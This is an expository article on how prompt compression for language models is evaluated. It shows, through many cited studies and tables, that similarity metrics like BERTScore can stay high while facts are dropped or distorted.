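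GPT-4 tended to keep nouns, adjectives and numbers, so the words that connect them are the most likely to be dropped. Zakazov and colleagues give an example from a sales meeting, in which customer acquisition cost (what a company spends to win a customer) fell by 12%. At compression targets of 30% and 50%, this became "customer cost decreased 12%", which could also mean that customers pay less. Sales to smaller businesses grew by 8%, slightly below a target of 10%. This became "grew 8% below target 10%", which a reader could take for a shortfall of 8%. Every percentage was kept, so a check of the numbers alone would find no loss. *UniCoRn* (2026), a benchmark of compression methods, describes a similar problem in tables, where deleting single tokens separates numbers from their row labels.

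### Comparing outputs with and without compression

Researchers often try to show that compression loses little by running a model on the full and shortened prompts and comparing the outputs. *Lexical Prompt Compression for Large Language Models* (Chokshi, 2026) does this for a compressor that uses fixed rules, such as deleting common words, and no neural network. Deleting common words removed 29.6% of the tokens, and GPT-4o-mini's outputs had an average BERTScore of 0.913 against its outputs from the full prompts. The study covers 18,630 pairs of outputs from 1,242 prompts under 15 sets of rules, so the 0.913 is an average over 1,242 pairs.

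The headline score of 0.913 is much closer to the study's score for two different stories than to its score for answers to almost identical prompts. Prompts that the rules left almost unchanged scored 0.978 rather than 1, because the model didn't always word its answer the same way. For creative writing, a rule set that removed a similar share of tokens scored 0.904, although Chokshi describes the new stories as different from the originals. If Chokshi used BERTScore's default encoder, for which unrelated sentences average about 0.83, rescaling 0.913 against that baseline would give about 0.49.

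Three hundred of the prompts had a correct answer, but the study does not report how many GPT-4o-mini got right after compression. On a test that asks for the most plausible ending to a short passage, BERTScore was 0.880 even though the model often picked a different ending. By the earlier arithmetic, changing one number in a 200-token answer lowers BERTScore by only about 0.001, yet Chokshi takes the high scores on factual questions to confirm that the facts were stable.

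### BERTScore beside question answering

Zakazov and colleagues measured similarity on meeting transcripts by having a model summarise each transcript before and after compression, then calculating the BERTScore between the two summaries. They measured accuracy by checking how many questions about the transcript a model could answer from the compressed version. Their compressor, Cmprsr, is a small language model trained to rewrite text more briefly. They compared it with LLMLingua-2 and with GPT-4.1-mini, which they simply prompted to compress.

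| Compressor and measure | 10% requested | 30% requested | 50% requested |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLMLingua-2, BERTScore | 0.864 | 0.889 | 0.905 |
| LLMLingua-2, questions answered | 0.17 | 0.33 | 0.41 |
| GPT-4.1-mini, BERTScore | 0.882 | 0.895 | 0.900 |
| GPT-4.1-mini, questions answered | 0.16 | 0.26 | 0.29 |
| Cmprsr, BERTScore | 0.878 | 0.903 | 0.911 |
| Cmprsr, questions answered | 0.20 | 0.35 | 0.43 |

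When LLMLingua-2 kept 10% of the text instead of 50%, accuracy fell by more than half but BERTScore fell by only 0.041. The paper's appendix describes BERTScore's range as "very narrow" and gives this as the reason for reporting four decimal places, though the tables print three. Extra decimal places make small differences visible but don't show how much information a difference of 0.01 represents.

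The two measures can also rank compressors in opposite orders. At a requested 30%, GPT-4.1-mini had a higher BERTScore than LLMLingua-2 but answered fewer questions, although both kept nearly the same amount of text. GPT-4.1-mini may have kept the main points, which a summary needs, and dropped details needed to answer the questions. The pattern was less clear on LongBench, a collection of long-document tasks, where LLMLingua-2's accuracy was 0.17, 0.20 and 0.16 as it kept more text, while BERTScore rose steadily.

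Pan and colleagues had found a similar mismatch with the older LLMLingua. Accuracy on meeting questions fell from 87.8% with the full transcripts to 67.5% with the compressed ones, but BERTScore fell only from 0.890 to 0.864. LLMLingua-2 did much better, with 86.9% accuracy and a BERTScore of 0.883, while keeping about a third of the tokens. Zakazov and colleagues measured only 33% accuracy at a similar rate on the same collection of transcripts. Each team wrote its own questions, which may explain much of the gap.

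Pan and colleagues also had GPT-4 rebuild transcripts from the compressed text, and concluded that no essential information was missing. In one published example, however, a programme's three and a half years in California became the speaker's three and a half years with the programme. High similarity is weak evidence that no essential information was lost, since rebuilt news articles in *Text-Preserving Lossy Text Compression* had similarity scores near 0.84 with 3% of their facts intact.

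### A diffusion model and school maths

Huang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt Compression in Diffusion Large Language Models*, used LLMLingua-2 to compress prompts for LLaDA to about half their length. LLaDA starts with a row of blanks and fills them in over many passes, instead of writing from left to right. On 250 school maths problems, it answered 52.0% correctly from the full text and 25.6% from the compressed text.

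When LLaDA rebuilt the problems from their compressed versions, the rebuilt problems had a BERTScore of 0.936 against the originals. Recall (0.929) was lower than precision (0.944), which Huang and colleagues read as a sign that information had been omitted rather than invented. The rebuilt problems were no more useful than the compressed ones, as LLaDA's answers matched its original answers 35.2% of the time with the rebuilt problems and 35.6% with the compressed ones.

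Huang and colleagues compared LLaDA's summaries from full and compressed prompts. The BERTScore was 0.944 for news and 0.910 for conversations, and they concluded that summarisation is relatively robust. But unlike the maths problems, the summaries had no exact test. Since the rebuilt maths problems had a BERTScore of 0.936 even though most answers changed, 0.944 is not strong evidence that a summary kept its facts.

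### Why summaries look unharmed

Kummer, Jurkschat and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt Compression in the Wild*, used LLMLingua-2 to cut LongBench prompts from an average of about 10,300 tokens to 3,000. Summary scores remained stable at compression ratios of up to 5.7. (One collection of news summaries hardly tested this, because its inputs were short and the average ratio was 1.26.)

Compression hurt performance most on artificial tasks that depend on the structure of a text. Finding a particular passage requires the paragraph numbers, which compression removed, and accuracy fell to below 50% in some cases. On a passage-counting task, accuracy fell from below 20% to below 4.5%. Question answering also got worse for models that can process long inputs, but Mistral 7B's performance stayed about the same or improved slightly. The model's limit is 8,000 tokens, so some of its "full" prompts were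 already missing text before compression.

The summary scores may have stayed stable because the source is redundant. A summary needs only the main points, which a long document may repeat, so deleting many words does little harm. Alternatively, the summaries may have lost facts with little effect on the metric. The scores would be stable in either case, so they aren't enough to show which explanation is right.

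Pan and colleagues' results on LongBench illustrate the difficulty. The table shows each compressor's scores when it had to reduce the prompt to about 2,000 tokens. Selective-Context is an older method that, like LLMLingua, removes predictable text.

| Input | Questions about one document | Summaries |
|---|---|---|
| Full documents | 39.7 | 26.5 |
| LLMLingua-2 | 29.8 | 25.3 |
| LLMLingua | 22.4 | 24.5 |
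| Selective-Context | 16.2 | 24.4 |
| No document | 15.6 | 15.6 |

With Selective-Context, the model answered questions barely better than with no document, yet its summaries scored nearly as well as those from full documents. The table shows that three compressors with very different results on questions had almost the same summary scores. It doesn't prove that the summaries lost facts, because the questions and summaries concern different documents.

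### Checking the claims in the summaries

Deciding between the two explanations requires comparing the summaries with the source. *Understanding and Improving Information Preservation in Prompt Compression for LLMs* (Łajewska, Hardalov and colleagues, 2025) makes this comparison for Mistral-7B's summaries of scientific papers. It tests the older LLMLingua and xRAG, a "soft" compressor that replaces the whole text with a single embedding. A language model split each summary into claims and rated how well the source paper supported each one. The grounding score is the average of these ratings.

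| Input to Mistral-7B | Average prompt length (words) | BERTScore | Grounding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full paper | 6,424 | 0.834 | 0.97 |
| LLMLingua | 329 | 0.805 | 0.62 |
| xRAG | 27 | 0.803 | 0.39 |

BERTScore fell by about 4% with either compressor, but many more claims in the summaries lacked support in the source paper. Łajewska and colleagues explain the small drop in BERTScore by redundancy, since a 200-word abstract leaves out most of a paper. Redundancy can't be the whole explanation, because a model that still had the main points should have written mostly supported claims. Their examples show that an xRAG embedding mainly captures the general topic, and a summary on the right topic can get a high BERTScore.

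This is good evidence that the metric missed a real loss, but LLMLingua kept only about a twentieth of the words here, which is much heavier compression than in most of the other studies. The grounding score also ignores omissions, as other factual-consistency metrics do. At compression ratios of two to five, redundancy may still explain much of the stability. However, *An Empirical Study on Prompt Compression for Large Language Models* (2025), which used three commercial models, found that every method it tested appeared to increase hallucinations, mainly through information loss.

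Łajewska and colleagues' results on QuAC, a set of conversational questions about Wikipedia passages, show why a percentage drop in BERTScore can mislead. Mistral-7B scored 0.869 with the full passage and 0.834 with no passage, a drop of only 0.035. With LLMLingua it scored 0.846, which is only 3% below the full-passage score but about two thirds of the drop from removing the passage entirely. Testing without any source takes little compute and gives the score a meaningful lower limit.

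They also measured entity recall, the share of names, dates, numbers and similar items that survive compression. They asked Mistral-7B to write out the text behind each xRAG embedding. For texts outside xRAG's training data, 28% of the entities reappeared. When each sentence had its own embedding, retraining xRAG on shorter pieces of text raised the share from 13% to 50%, though numbers remained the hardest to recover. These figures may understate what an embedding contains, because they count only what Mistral-7B can put into words.

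The evaluation didn't include entity counts for LLMLingua, on the grounds that deleting words adds no new content and leaves readable text. That rules out invented content in the compressed prompt but not omissions, and missing names would have been easy to count.

### The cost in facts

These papers show how much compression changes a chosen score, which may not match how much information it removes. Questions about the source measure the loss more directly, especially if the compressor didn't know them in advance. In *Evaluating Context Compaction on the Questions That Come Later* (2026), LLMLingua-2 did better than random deletion on such questions when both kept the same number of tokens, so it selects useful words. With about a quarter of the text, a reader model answered 80.3% of questions correctly on one reading-comprehension test. A similarity score can't show how many facts LLMLingua-2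 loses.

The amount of text removed is also a poor guide to information loss. In one *UniCoRn* example, a compressor discarded 99% of the text but kept the sentence that gave a pressure of 10.1 gigapascals, and the model answered correctly. When a soft compressor encoded the same documents as embeddings, the model incorrectly answered about 1 gigapascal.

Question answering can also fail to detect lost information, because a model may know the answer from training. To get around this, Lei and Liu deleted evidence from LLMLingua-2's output and looked for effects beyond the answer.

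Another approach is to put lost facts back. Lee and colleagues studied cases where compressing a company filing had changed a model's investment decision. Restoring the missing caveats and comparisons brought back the original decision in 37% of these cases, compared with 16–19% when the same number of random or routine facts from the filing were added. The recovery therefore depended on which facts were restored, not just on having more text.

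## Experiments that delete text and let a language model rebuild it

Pan and colleagues claimed that compression loses nothing essential, citing as evidence that GPT-4 could rebuild the full text. Whether this supports their claim depends on how a model fills in the missing text.

Language models are good at repairing damaged text. In *Unnatural Error Correction*, Cao, Kojima and colleagues (2023) shuffled the letters of every word in news sentences, and GPT-4 undid more than 95% of the damage, measured in single-character edits. Shuffling keeps every letter, but deletion removes some, so a model may have to fill a gap with something that the text no longer contains.

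### Deleting words from news articles

In *Text-Preserving Lossy Text Compression*, Zou, Tong and Li looked for a cheap way to store text that a language model could expand again later. They compared several rules for choosing what to delete, at nine retention rates from 0.9 down to 0.1. Their simplest successful rule uses word frequency, and the experiment works like this:

1. A program looks up how common each word of a BBC news article is in English and sorts the words into three classes: rare, medium and common.
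2. It divides the deletions among the classes according to how much of the article each one makes up.
3. Within each class it deletes whole words at random, leaving numbers and punctuation in place. "Repairs will cost £4 million" might become "Repairs £4 million".
4. Gemini 2.0 Flash, a Google model, receives the thinned text with instructions to restore the missing parts without paraphrasing or adding meaning.
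5. Automatic metrics compare the rebuilt article with the original.

| Retention rate | BERTScore | ROUGE-L | Entity recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.984 | 0.923 | 0.937 |
| 0.5 | 0.931 | 0.664 | 0.722 |
| 0.1 | 0.853 | 0.191 | 0.268 |

ROUGE-L loses about four fifths of its value from the top row to the bottom and entity recall loses about 70%, but BERTScore loses only 13%. The three measures fall together at high retention rates, which Zou, Tong and Li interpret as a sign that the model is restoring the source. When the measures diverge, they conclude that the output is becoming a fluent substitute for the source.

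A rule that kept fewer names also got a higher BERTScore. This rule sorts tokens into kinds, such as spaces, punctuation and common words, and deletes the kinds whose removal lowers BERTScore least per character. At a retention rate of 0.5, it reached a BERTScore of 0.948, compared with 0.931 for the frequency rule, but its entity recall was lower (0.653 against 0.722). That is unsurprising, since names play no part in the calculation used to decide what to delete.

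### Counting the facts that survive

Entity recall only roughly measures how many facts survive, because a rebuilt article can contain all the right names and connect them to the wrong events. Zou, Tong and Li therefore had four people check 54 rebuilt texts against the originals. The annotators labelled three to five facts per text as preserved, distorted or missing, without knowing which deletion rule had been applied or how much text had been deleted. They made 1,062 judgements in total.

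The texts came from the score-guided rule and from a version of the frequency rule with six classes instead of three. The table's fact columns come from the annotators. The BERTScores are averages over the 200 articles in the main experiment, and the last column shows these averages rescaled with the earlier formula, using a baseline of 0.84.

| Rule and retention rate | Preserved | Distorted | Missing | BERTScore | Rescaled |
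|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequency, 0.5 | 0.47 | 0.35 | 0.18 | 0.924 | 0.52 |
| Frequency, 0.3 | 0.16 | 0.31 | 0.54 | 0.878 | 0.24 |
| Frequency, 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.12 | 0.88 | 0.842 | 0.01 |
| Score-guided, 0.5 | 0.58 | 0.29 | 0.13 | 0.948 | 0.68 |
| Score-guided, 0.3 | 0.26 | 0.43 | 0.32 | 0.892 | 0.33 |
| Score-guided, 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.24 | 0.71 | 0.840 | 0.00 |

At a retention rate of 0.1, about 3% of the facts survived on average, but BERTScore was near 0.84, while ROUGE-L was 0.14. Even unrelated English texts get a high raw BERTScore, so nearly all of its useful range on these articles is between 0.84 and 1.

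In the rescaled column, the rows at 0.1 are near zero because the baseline was set to match them. The other four rows were not used to set the baseline, and their scores are 0.05 to 0.10 above the share of facts preserved. Rescaling turns a raw score of 0.88, which looks respectable, into 0.24, much closer to the 16% of facts that survived. Each row of human labels is based on only about nine texts, so the close match may be partly luck.

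Across all 54 texts, the share of preserved facts had a Spearman correlation of 0.78 with BERTScore, much higher than BERTScore's correlations with human ratings of long answers. But the texts range from half complete to almost empty. Deleting more words lowers both the number of facts and the score, so the two would correlate even if BERTScore couldn't distinguish between texts that had lost the same amount. Someone choosing between two compressors at the same retention rate needs the correlation within that rate, which Zou, Tong and Li don't report.

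The kind of damage also changes with the retention rate. At 0.1 most of the lost facts were missing, but at 0.5 a lost fact was about twice as likely to be distorted as missing. Distortion is worse for a reader, because a missing fact can at least prompt a question. In one published example, "general election" was rebuilt as "general Kennedy". A wrong surname or year would not be as easy to spot.

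Three of the four annotators co-wrote the paper, though none of them knew the conditions. The annotators agreed moderately on the three labels (pairwise Cohen's kappa of 0.40 to 0.59) and disagreed mostly about whether a fact was distorted or missing. On whether a fact had survived, kappa was 0.49 to 0.79.

### The same count by two language models

To cover more rules and retention rates, Zou, Tong and Li gave the annotators' task to two LLM judges, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6, which each judged about 5,100 rebuilt texts. On the 54 texts that people had labelled, agreement with individual annotators ranged from 0.53 to 0.71 for Claude and from 0.54 to 0.59 for GPT, at least as high as the annotators' agreement with each other. For the score-guided rule, Claude judged 53%, 24% and 9% of the facts to be preserved at the three retention rates, compared with 58%, 26% and 5%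 for the annotators.

These judges also assessed light deletion, which the human study left out. With the three-class frequency rule and a retention rate of 0.9, Claude counted 93% of the facts as preserved and GPT counted 91%, while BERTScore was 0.984. At a retention rate of 0.7, the judges' figures fell to 80% and 74%, but BERTScore was still 0.965. Many papers would present that score as near-perfect reconstruction, although the judges counted a fifth to a quarter of the facts as lost or distorted.

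The two judges, Claude and GPT, agreed well on whether facts survived (kappa of 0.88) but differed on whether texts contained invented claims. In one set of badly damaged texts, Claude flagged 36% for invented claims and GPT flagged 73%. The shares of surviving facts are therefore more trustworthy than the invention rates.

### Deleting every other character

The gap between BERTScore and surviving facts was widest for the crudest rule, which deletes characters at regular intervals regardless of word boundaries. At a retention rate of 0.5, it deletes every second character, counting spaces. The sentence "Buses will use Mill Road." from the bridge notice would become "Bsswl s ilRa.", and a reader probably couldn't recover the bus route from that.

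Gemini still wrote fluent news prose from articles with this much text deleted, but Claude found only 1% of the original facts in it, and none at lower retention rates. The rebuilt articles had a BERTScore of about 0.83 at a retention rate of 0.5, and it stayed above 0.80 at all lower rates. ROUGE-L was 0.15. Only 9% of the original entities reappeared, and 79% of the entities in the rebuilt articles had no match in the originals.

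Zou, Tong and Li also trained a simple classifier to sort intact BBC articles into five topics, then tested it on the rebuilt ones. It picked the right topic for 41% of articles rebuilt after losing every second character, compared with about 20% for guessing. When only a tenth of the text had been kept, it got 23%.

This goes further than Deutsch and Roth's topic-matching explanation of BERTScore's behaviour. Their summaries covered the same news events as the references, but most of these rebuilt articles seem to have drifted to a different subject, and they still scored above 0.8. Like the originals, they are English news writing, and the classifier result suggests that this is enough for a high score.

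The floor depends on the encoder, so 0.84 can't be assumed to hold in other studies. Zou, Tong and Li used a Chinese encoder on Chinese official news, and similarly thinned text scored about 0.65. In Łajewska and colleagues' test of xRAG embeddings, rebuilt texts that kept 28% of the entities had an average BERTScore of 0.66. The frequency rule at 0.1 kept 27% of the entities and scored 0.853. The two experiments used different texts and kinds of compression, but a difference of nearly 0.2 at almost the same entity recall shows how little a raw score means by itself.

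### A longer text scores higher

Google retired Gemini 2.0 Flash while Zou, Tong and Li were revising their paper, so they repeated some of the rebuilding on the same thinned articles with its successor, Gemini 2.5 Flash. At a retention rate of 0.1, the average BERTScore rose from 0.853 to 0.869.

Gemini 2.5 Flash recovered more than the older model from the same remaining text, but the increase seems to come from new instructions that asked for a text about as long as the original, not from the newer model. In a separate run with the old instructions, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 0.854, almost exactly the older model's score, and its rebuilt articles were only 19% as long as the originals.

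Those extra words came from the model's general knowledge of how news articles read, not from the article, because the thinned text was identical. The increase of 0.016 is as large as many of the differences between deletion rules that the paper treats as meaningful, so a researcher who changed the prompt between two experiments could easily mistake the prompt's effect for better compression.

Fine-tuning, meaning further training on examples of the task, raised scores more. Training a small Llama model on about 2,000 BBC passages raised its BERTScore at a retention rate of 0.1 from 0.844 to 0.883 on the same kind of thinned text. Some of this gain may be real recovery, since a model that has learned the deletion rule can work backwards from it, and some may be better imitation of BBC style. Zou, Tong and Li didn't report entity recall for the fine-tuned model, so we can't tell how much of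 the gain comes from each.

A model that writes more also has more room for error. The unsupported-entity rate is the share of entities in a rebuilt text that have no match in the original. Under the frequency rule, this rate rose from 4% at a retention rate of 0.9 to 13% at 0.5 and 24% at 0.1. Another rule deletes the tokens that a small language model predicts most easily, and its prompt specified full-length output. At a retention rate of 0.1, its rebuilt passages were 28% longer than the originals, and 54% of their entities were unsupported. Halving the retained text, to about 30 characters per passage, raised that share to 75%. Entity recall fell from 18% to 8%, and BERTScore fell from 0.874 to 0.863.

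These percentages overstate the amount of outright invention. The four annotators confirmed an invented claim in only 4 of the 54 texts they checked. Zou, Tong and Li conclude that most unsupported entities are distorted versions of real ones, such as a name with the wrong first half.

### Restoring and guessing

When a model fills a gap, it may be restoring something that the remaining text determines or guessing something that fits, and the sentence is equally fluent either way.

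Restoring is possible when only one candidate makes sense. Sperduti and Moreo (2025), in *Typoglycemia under the Hood*, worked out why shuffled words are usually readable. They took a vocabulary of almost 1.1 million distinct words from a large collection of British English and checked which ones become identical once the order of the inner letters no longer counts, as "form" and "from" do. Only 1,372 did. When they hid such a word in a sentence and had BERT choose between the candidates, it picked the right one about 97% of the time. (BERT had the rest of the sentence intact, which a model repairing a thoroughly damaged text does not.)

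*Word Form Matters* (2025) found that when a word's letters are shuffled, language models rebuild it mainly from those letters and much less from the surrounding words. Deleting the whole word removes the letters, so a model has only the context to rebuild it from.

Information theory has a measure for the difference. If the candidates for a gap have probabilities $p_1, p_2, \dots$ given everything the model has read and knows, the uncertainty left in the gap is

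$$H = -\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i$$

bits. For "dcmnttn" in an article about paperwork, "documentation" has a probability close to 1 and $H$ is close to 0. Suppose instead that the bridge notice has lost the name of the road and the town has eight roads that buses could use, all equally likely. Then $H$ is 3 bits, and a model that names one of them will be right one time in eight. It will write "Buses will use Station Road" with exactly the same confidence as "documentation".

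The example "dcmnttn" comes from another of Zou, Tong and Li's rules, which removes spaces and shortens words by deleting vowels and, if necessary, cutting off their ends. At a retention rate of 0.5, this rule left only 13.5% of the entities intact, but Gemini restored 73.1% of the damaged ones. The frequency rule left 61.6% intact, and Gemini restored 32.3% of the rest. After reconstruction, entity recall was similar, at 76.0% for the vowel rule and 72.2% for the frequency rule, but the vowel rule relied much more on Gemini to restore entities.

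Those figures include a small additional loss. If Gemini had kept every entity that remained in the frequency-thinned articles, recall would have been about 74%. It was 72.2%, so the model must have dropped or altered a few of them.

The shortening rule stops working well at low retention rates. Its entity recall was 26% at a retention rate of 0.3 and 2% at 0.1, where 88% of the rebuilt entities were unsupported. When too many letters are missing, several words fit the same fragment, so the model has to guess, and its output doesn't show where it starts guessing.

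In one published example, the two kinds of filling in mix within a single sentence. Labour and the Liberal Democrats had said that a party's sums "do not add up". Deletion removed both "Labour" and "not", leaving "the sums do add", and the model correctly restored both words. British politics makes that a sensible guess, but a sentence saying that the sums did add up could have left almost the same text after deletion.

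In the other example, the original sentence reported that Kathleen Turner won a Golden Globe in 1985 for the film Romancing the Stone. Deletion left only "Swash adventure Rom Douglas's Kathleen 1985". The model recovered the film's title and Turner's surname, which can be inferred from the fragments with some knowledge of cinema. But it omitted the award and used its year as the film's release date, stating that the film "was released in 1985". The rebuilt sentence had a BERTScore of 0.926.

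A reader without the original can't tell which parts of the rebuilt text were restored and which were guessed. Zou, Tong and Li worry about this particularly for AI agents that store shortened records of past conversations and later read only the rebuilt version. In such cases they recommend deleting little text, keeping a separate exact copy of names, quantities and commitments, and labelling rebuilt text as such.

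### When a model rebuilds the text correctly

If a model can correctly reconstruct the original from the compressed text, it seems fair to say that compression lost nothing. An old argument supports Pan and colleagues.

In *Prediction and Entropy of Printed English* (1951), Shannon had a person guess a passage one letter at a time and corrected each mistake. The person got 89 of 129 letters right. Shannon then wrote a reduced version of the passage, with a dash for each correct guess and the real letter for each wrong one. He argued that this version contained the same information as the original, because an identical twin of the guesser could use it to rebuild the passage without error.

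Shannon's argument is sound, but the deletion experiments don't meet its conditions. Each dash in his reduced text marked the place of a letter that someone had already guessed correctly. The deletion rules remove words without checking whether a model can restore them, and they don't mark the gaps. Shannon also needed the reader to be a perfect twin of the guesser. According to a footnote in *LLMLingua* (2023), GPT-4 could reconstruct compressed prompts that GPT-3.5-Turbo struggled with. The information lost from a compressed prompt therefore depends partly on which model reads it.

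Zou, Tong and Li provide a more direct check. They also compressed 100 BBC passages with LLMLingua-2 and had Gemini 2.5 Flash rebuild them.

| Share of characters kept | BERTScore | Entity recall | Unsupported entities |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.92 | 0.986 | 0.974 | 0.043 |
| 0.57 | 0.946 | 0.856 | 0.123 |
| 0.34 | 0.912 | 0.643 | 0.260 |
| 0.10 | 0.881 | 0.307 | 0.478 |

Pan and colleagues' compressed transcripts kept about a third of their tokens, close to the share in the third row. In that row, over a third of the original entities were missing after rebuilding, and about a quarter of the entities in the rebuilt text had no match in the original. LLMLingua-2 learned its deletions from meeting transcripts, so it may work less well on news, and GPT-4 might have rebuilt the passages better than Gemini did. Still, the claim that nothing essential is lost looks reasonable for the top row but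 much too strong for the third. LLMLingua-2 was also the best of the tested compressors at keeping names under heavy compression, so the others would do worse.

The topic classifier provides the strongest evidence for the optimistic view. With the frequency rule at a retention rate of 0.1, it assigned 88% of the rebuilt articles to the right topic, compared with 99% of the originals. Given a human-written summary, a search program ranked the matching article first out of 200 in 98% of cases.

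But at that rate Claude counted 12% of the facts as preserved and GPT 7%. Both tasks are easy without the other facts, because a few rare names are enough to separate politics from sport, or one article from 199 others. Łajewska and colleagues had already warned that models can often solve benchmark tasks with only the general topic or the main entities. Rebuilding the text also hardly helped the classifier, which got 85% right with the deleted text still missing.

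Rebuilding the text helped a great deal with the score-guided rule, which breaks up words so that the classifier can't recognise them. At a retention rate of 0.7, the classifier was right on 54% of the thinned articles and 98% of the rebuilt ones. Gemini had only the thinned text to work from, so it must have recovered the topics from that, with help from its training. A poor result on compressed text therefore doesn't prove that the information is gone, because a different program may still be able to extract it.

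A successful rebuild is good evidence about information loss only if someone has checked the rebuilt facts against the source. A high similarity score or a correct topic is not enough, because a rebuilt text can have both and still lack most of the facts.

### Old news and short passages

The BBC articles come from a public collection released in 2006, and some of them discuss the 2005 British election. The large amounts of web text used to train a language model may well include these articles, or at least other reports of the same events. Zou, Tong and Li acknowledge that this could make rebuilding easier. Cao and colleagues avoided the problem by using news from 2023 that was unlikely to be in GPT-4's training data. A model would have far less memorised text to draw on when rebuilding a company's internal minutes or a patient's notes, so recovery rates are probably higher for BBC news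 than for private documents.

The texts are also short. The paper describes its test set as passages of up to 512 characters, or a few sentences. The 200 texts in the main experiment must have been longer, because they contained 8,021 entities, about 40 each, compared with about eight in the 512-character passages. They were probably whole articles. Even a whole news article is much shorter than the reports and transcripts that people usually want to compress. Longer documents also repeat more of their content, which should make some gaps easier to fill.

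Similar tests on Wikipedia and Reddit texts produced the same high BERTScores when little of the original text was kept, but the counts of surviving facts cover only BBC news.

Rebuilding a text also differs from answering questions about it. A model rebuilding a whole article must fill every gap, whereas a question may concern only one sentence, and the words that matter may still be there. Cao and colleagues tested both abilities and found that GPT-4 restored shuffled sentences almost perfectly, but when it answered questions from them it got 87.8% of the benefit that intact evidence gave it. They measured the benefit against evidence whose letters they had replaced at random, to exclude lucky guesses and prior knowledge. In dialogues, arithmetic questions suffered more than other kinds. An answer can also stay correct after its evidence has gone, and comparing the rebuilt text with the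 original doesn't reveal this.

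## Experiments that remove the evidence and check whether the answer changes

If an answer depends on a piece of evidence, removing that evidence should change the answer. Researchers can test this by running a model on the full input and again with the evidence removed, then comparing the answers. If the answer stays the same, the model must have got it another way, such as from its training, from the rest of the text or by a lucky guess.

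### Random documents in place of relevant ones

Krishna, Roy and Iyyer ran an early test of this kind on paragraph-length answers in *Hurdles to Progress in Long-form Question Answering* (2021). They had built a system that searched Wikipedia for paragraphs relevant to a question and gave them to a language model, which wrote the answer. The questions came from a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations, and the system led the public leaderboard of KILT, a benchmark for programs that look up information. They then kept the model and the questions but replaced the relevant paragraphs with random ones from Wikipedia.

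Average ROUGE-L fell from 24.42 to 24.20 (on a scale of 0 to 100) when the model was given random paragraphs instead of relevant ones. In paired comparisons, volunteers preferred the answers written from relevant paragraphs 40% of the time and those written from random ones 33% of the time, with 27% ties. When the model chose its words more freely, they preferred the answers from relevant paragraphs 31% of the time and those from random ones 37% of the time. Each comparison had fewer than 200 ratings, so chance could explain both gaps.

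Krishna and colleagues concluded that their system did not use the documents it retrieved. They found three problems that could produce or hide such a result.

Crowdworkers checked 300 test questions and found that 81% had a paraphrase in the training data, so the model may have learned many answers in advance. But ROUGE-L was about the same for questions with a paraphrase (24.3) as for those without one (24.8). Either memorised answers mattered less than the overlap suggests, or ROUGE-L could not detect their effect.

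ROUGE-L also gave high scores to texts that answered nothing, as these results on the validation questions show.

| Text submitted as the answer | ROUGE-L |
|---|---|
| A random answer from the training data | 16.2 |
| The question, copied five times | 20.0 |
| RAG, an earlier system with retrieval | 16.1 |
| BART + DPR, another earlier system | 18.5 |
| The new system | 24.4 |
| The longest human answer | 21.2 |

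The new system scored three points higher than the human answers, although volunteers preferred the human answers by 68% to 14%. For one question about shielding electronics from solar flares, an unrelated answer about internet "fast lanes" scored 19.4, while the human answer scored 18.6.

The raters also struggled, as most were computer science students judging answers about history, politics or biology, and they needed about two minutes per pair. They had the most trouble when part of an answer was correct and the rest repeated or contradicted itself. Their near-even votes are therefore weak evidence that the two sets of answers were equally accurate. They could tell human answers from generated ones, but they reported that one answer in such pairs eventually went off topic, which is easier to notice than a wrong fact.

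The relevant documents did make the human answers slightly more predictable to the model, lowering its perplexity (a measure of how poorly a model predicts a text) from 18.1 to 17.8, but the answers the model wrote were no better.

### Deleting only the evidence

Compression usually removes a few sentences or words, a much smaller change than replacing every document. Lei and Liu tested these smaller losses. They count a case as silent evidence loss when some of the supporting evidence is gone but the model's complete answer is unchanged. The answer need not be correct, and the shortened text may still contain enough information to work it out.

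Any deletion shortens the input and might disturb the model, so a fair test needs a comparison. For each question, Lei and Liu deleted a sentence that annotators had marked as supporting the answer and, separately, another sentence with the same number of tokens from the same paragraph. The questions came from HotpotQA and 2WikiMultihopQA, where most answers combine facts from several Wikipedia paragraphs.

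In 63–78% of the pairs in the exploratory data, neither deletion changed the answer, so someone checking only the answers would have judged the two deletions equally harmless.

Some of these cases are less worrying than they look, because annotators marked sentences that support an answer, even if the answer can be reached without them. One question asks whether Herbert Lang and Jason Goss were born in the same place. A model answered "No" from the full text, and gave the same answer when the sentence with Lang's birthplace was removed. "No" is correct, but it is also the safest guess for any two people.

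MuSiQue, a third collection, allows a stricter test. It pairs each answerable question with a second version of the context that lacks key paragraphs and is officially labelled "unanswerable". Lei and Liu counted how often a correct answer from the answerable version reappeared with the unanswerable one.

| Model | Share of correct answers that reappeared | Count |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B | 22.4% | 103 of 460 |
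| Olmo-3-7B | 22.4% | 64 of 286 |
| Mistral-7B | 19.9% | 58 of 292 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 18.3% | 46 of 252 |

About a fifth of the correct answers therefore survived. MuSiQue's creators checked 50 of their labels by hand and agreed with 45, so some of the "unanswerable" texts may still have contained the answer.

A stable answer wasn't a good sign of accuracy either. When a model gave the same answer whether it was given the answerable text, the unanswerable text or a control of equal length, that answer was correct only 15–29% of the time.

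### Where the surviving answers come from

Memory explains few of the unchanged answers in Lei and Liu's data. They took 751 pairs in which the answer stayed the same even though the deletion had removed the only mention of the answer or of a name linking the facts together. The models answered correctly in only 87 cases when given the same questions without any text.

Larger models probably rely on memory more. *Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) defines a context as sufficient if a reader could construct a plausible answer from it. The researchers used a language model to sort question-and-context pairs by sufficiency, after checking that it agreed with human labels on 93% of 115 examples. Leading models of the time still answered 35–62% of questions correctly when the context was insufficient. The researchers believe that knowledge from training explains most of these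 correct answers. However, the models still answered many questions correctly after the researchers removed the questions that a model could answer with no context.

Their examples show several other ways a model can reach a correct answer. On a yes-or-no question, a guess has an even chance of being right. A text may also supply one step of the reasoning while the model already knows the next. For example, the text lists a film's actresses, and the model remembers which role one of them played on television. The program that sorted the contexts also made some mistakes.

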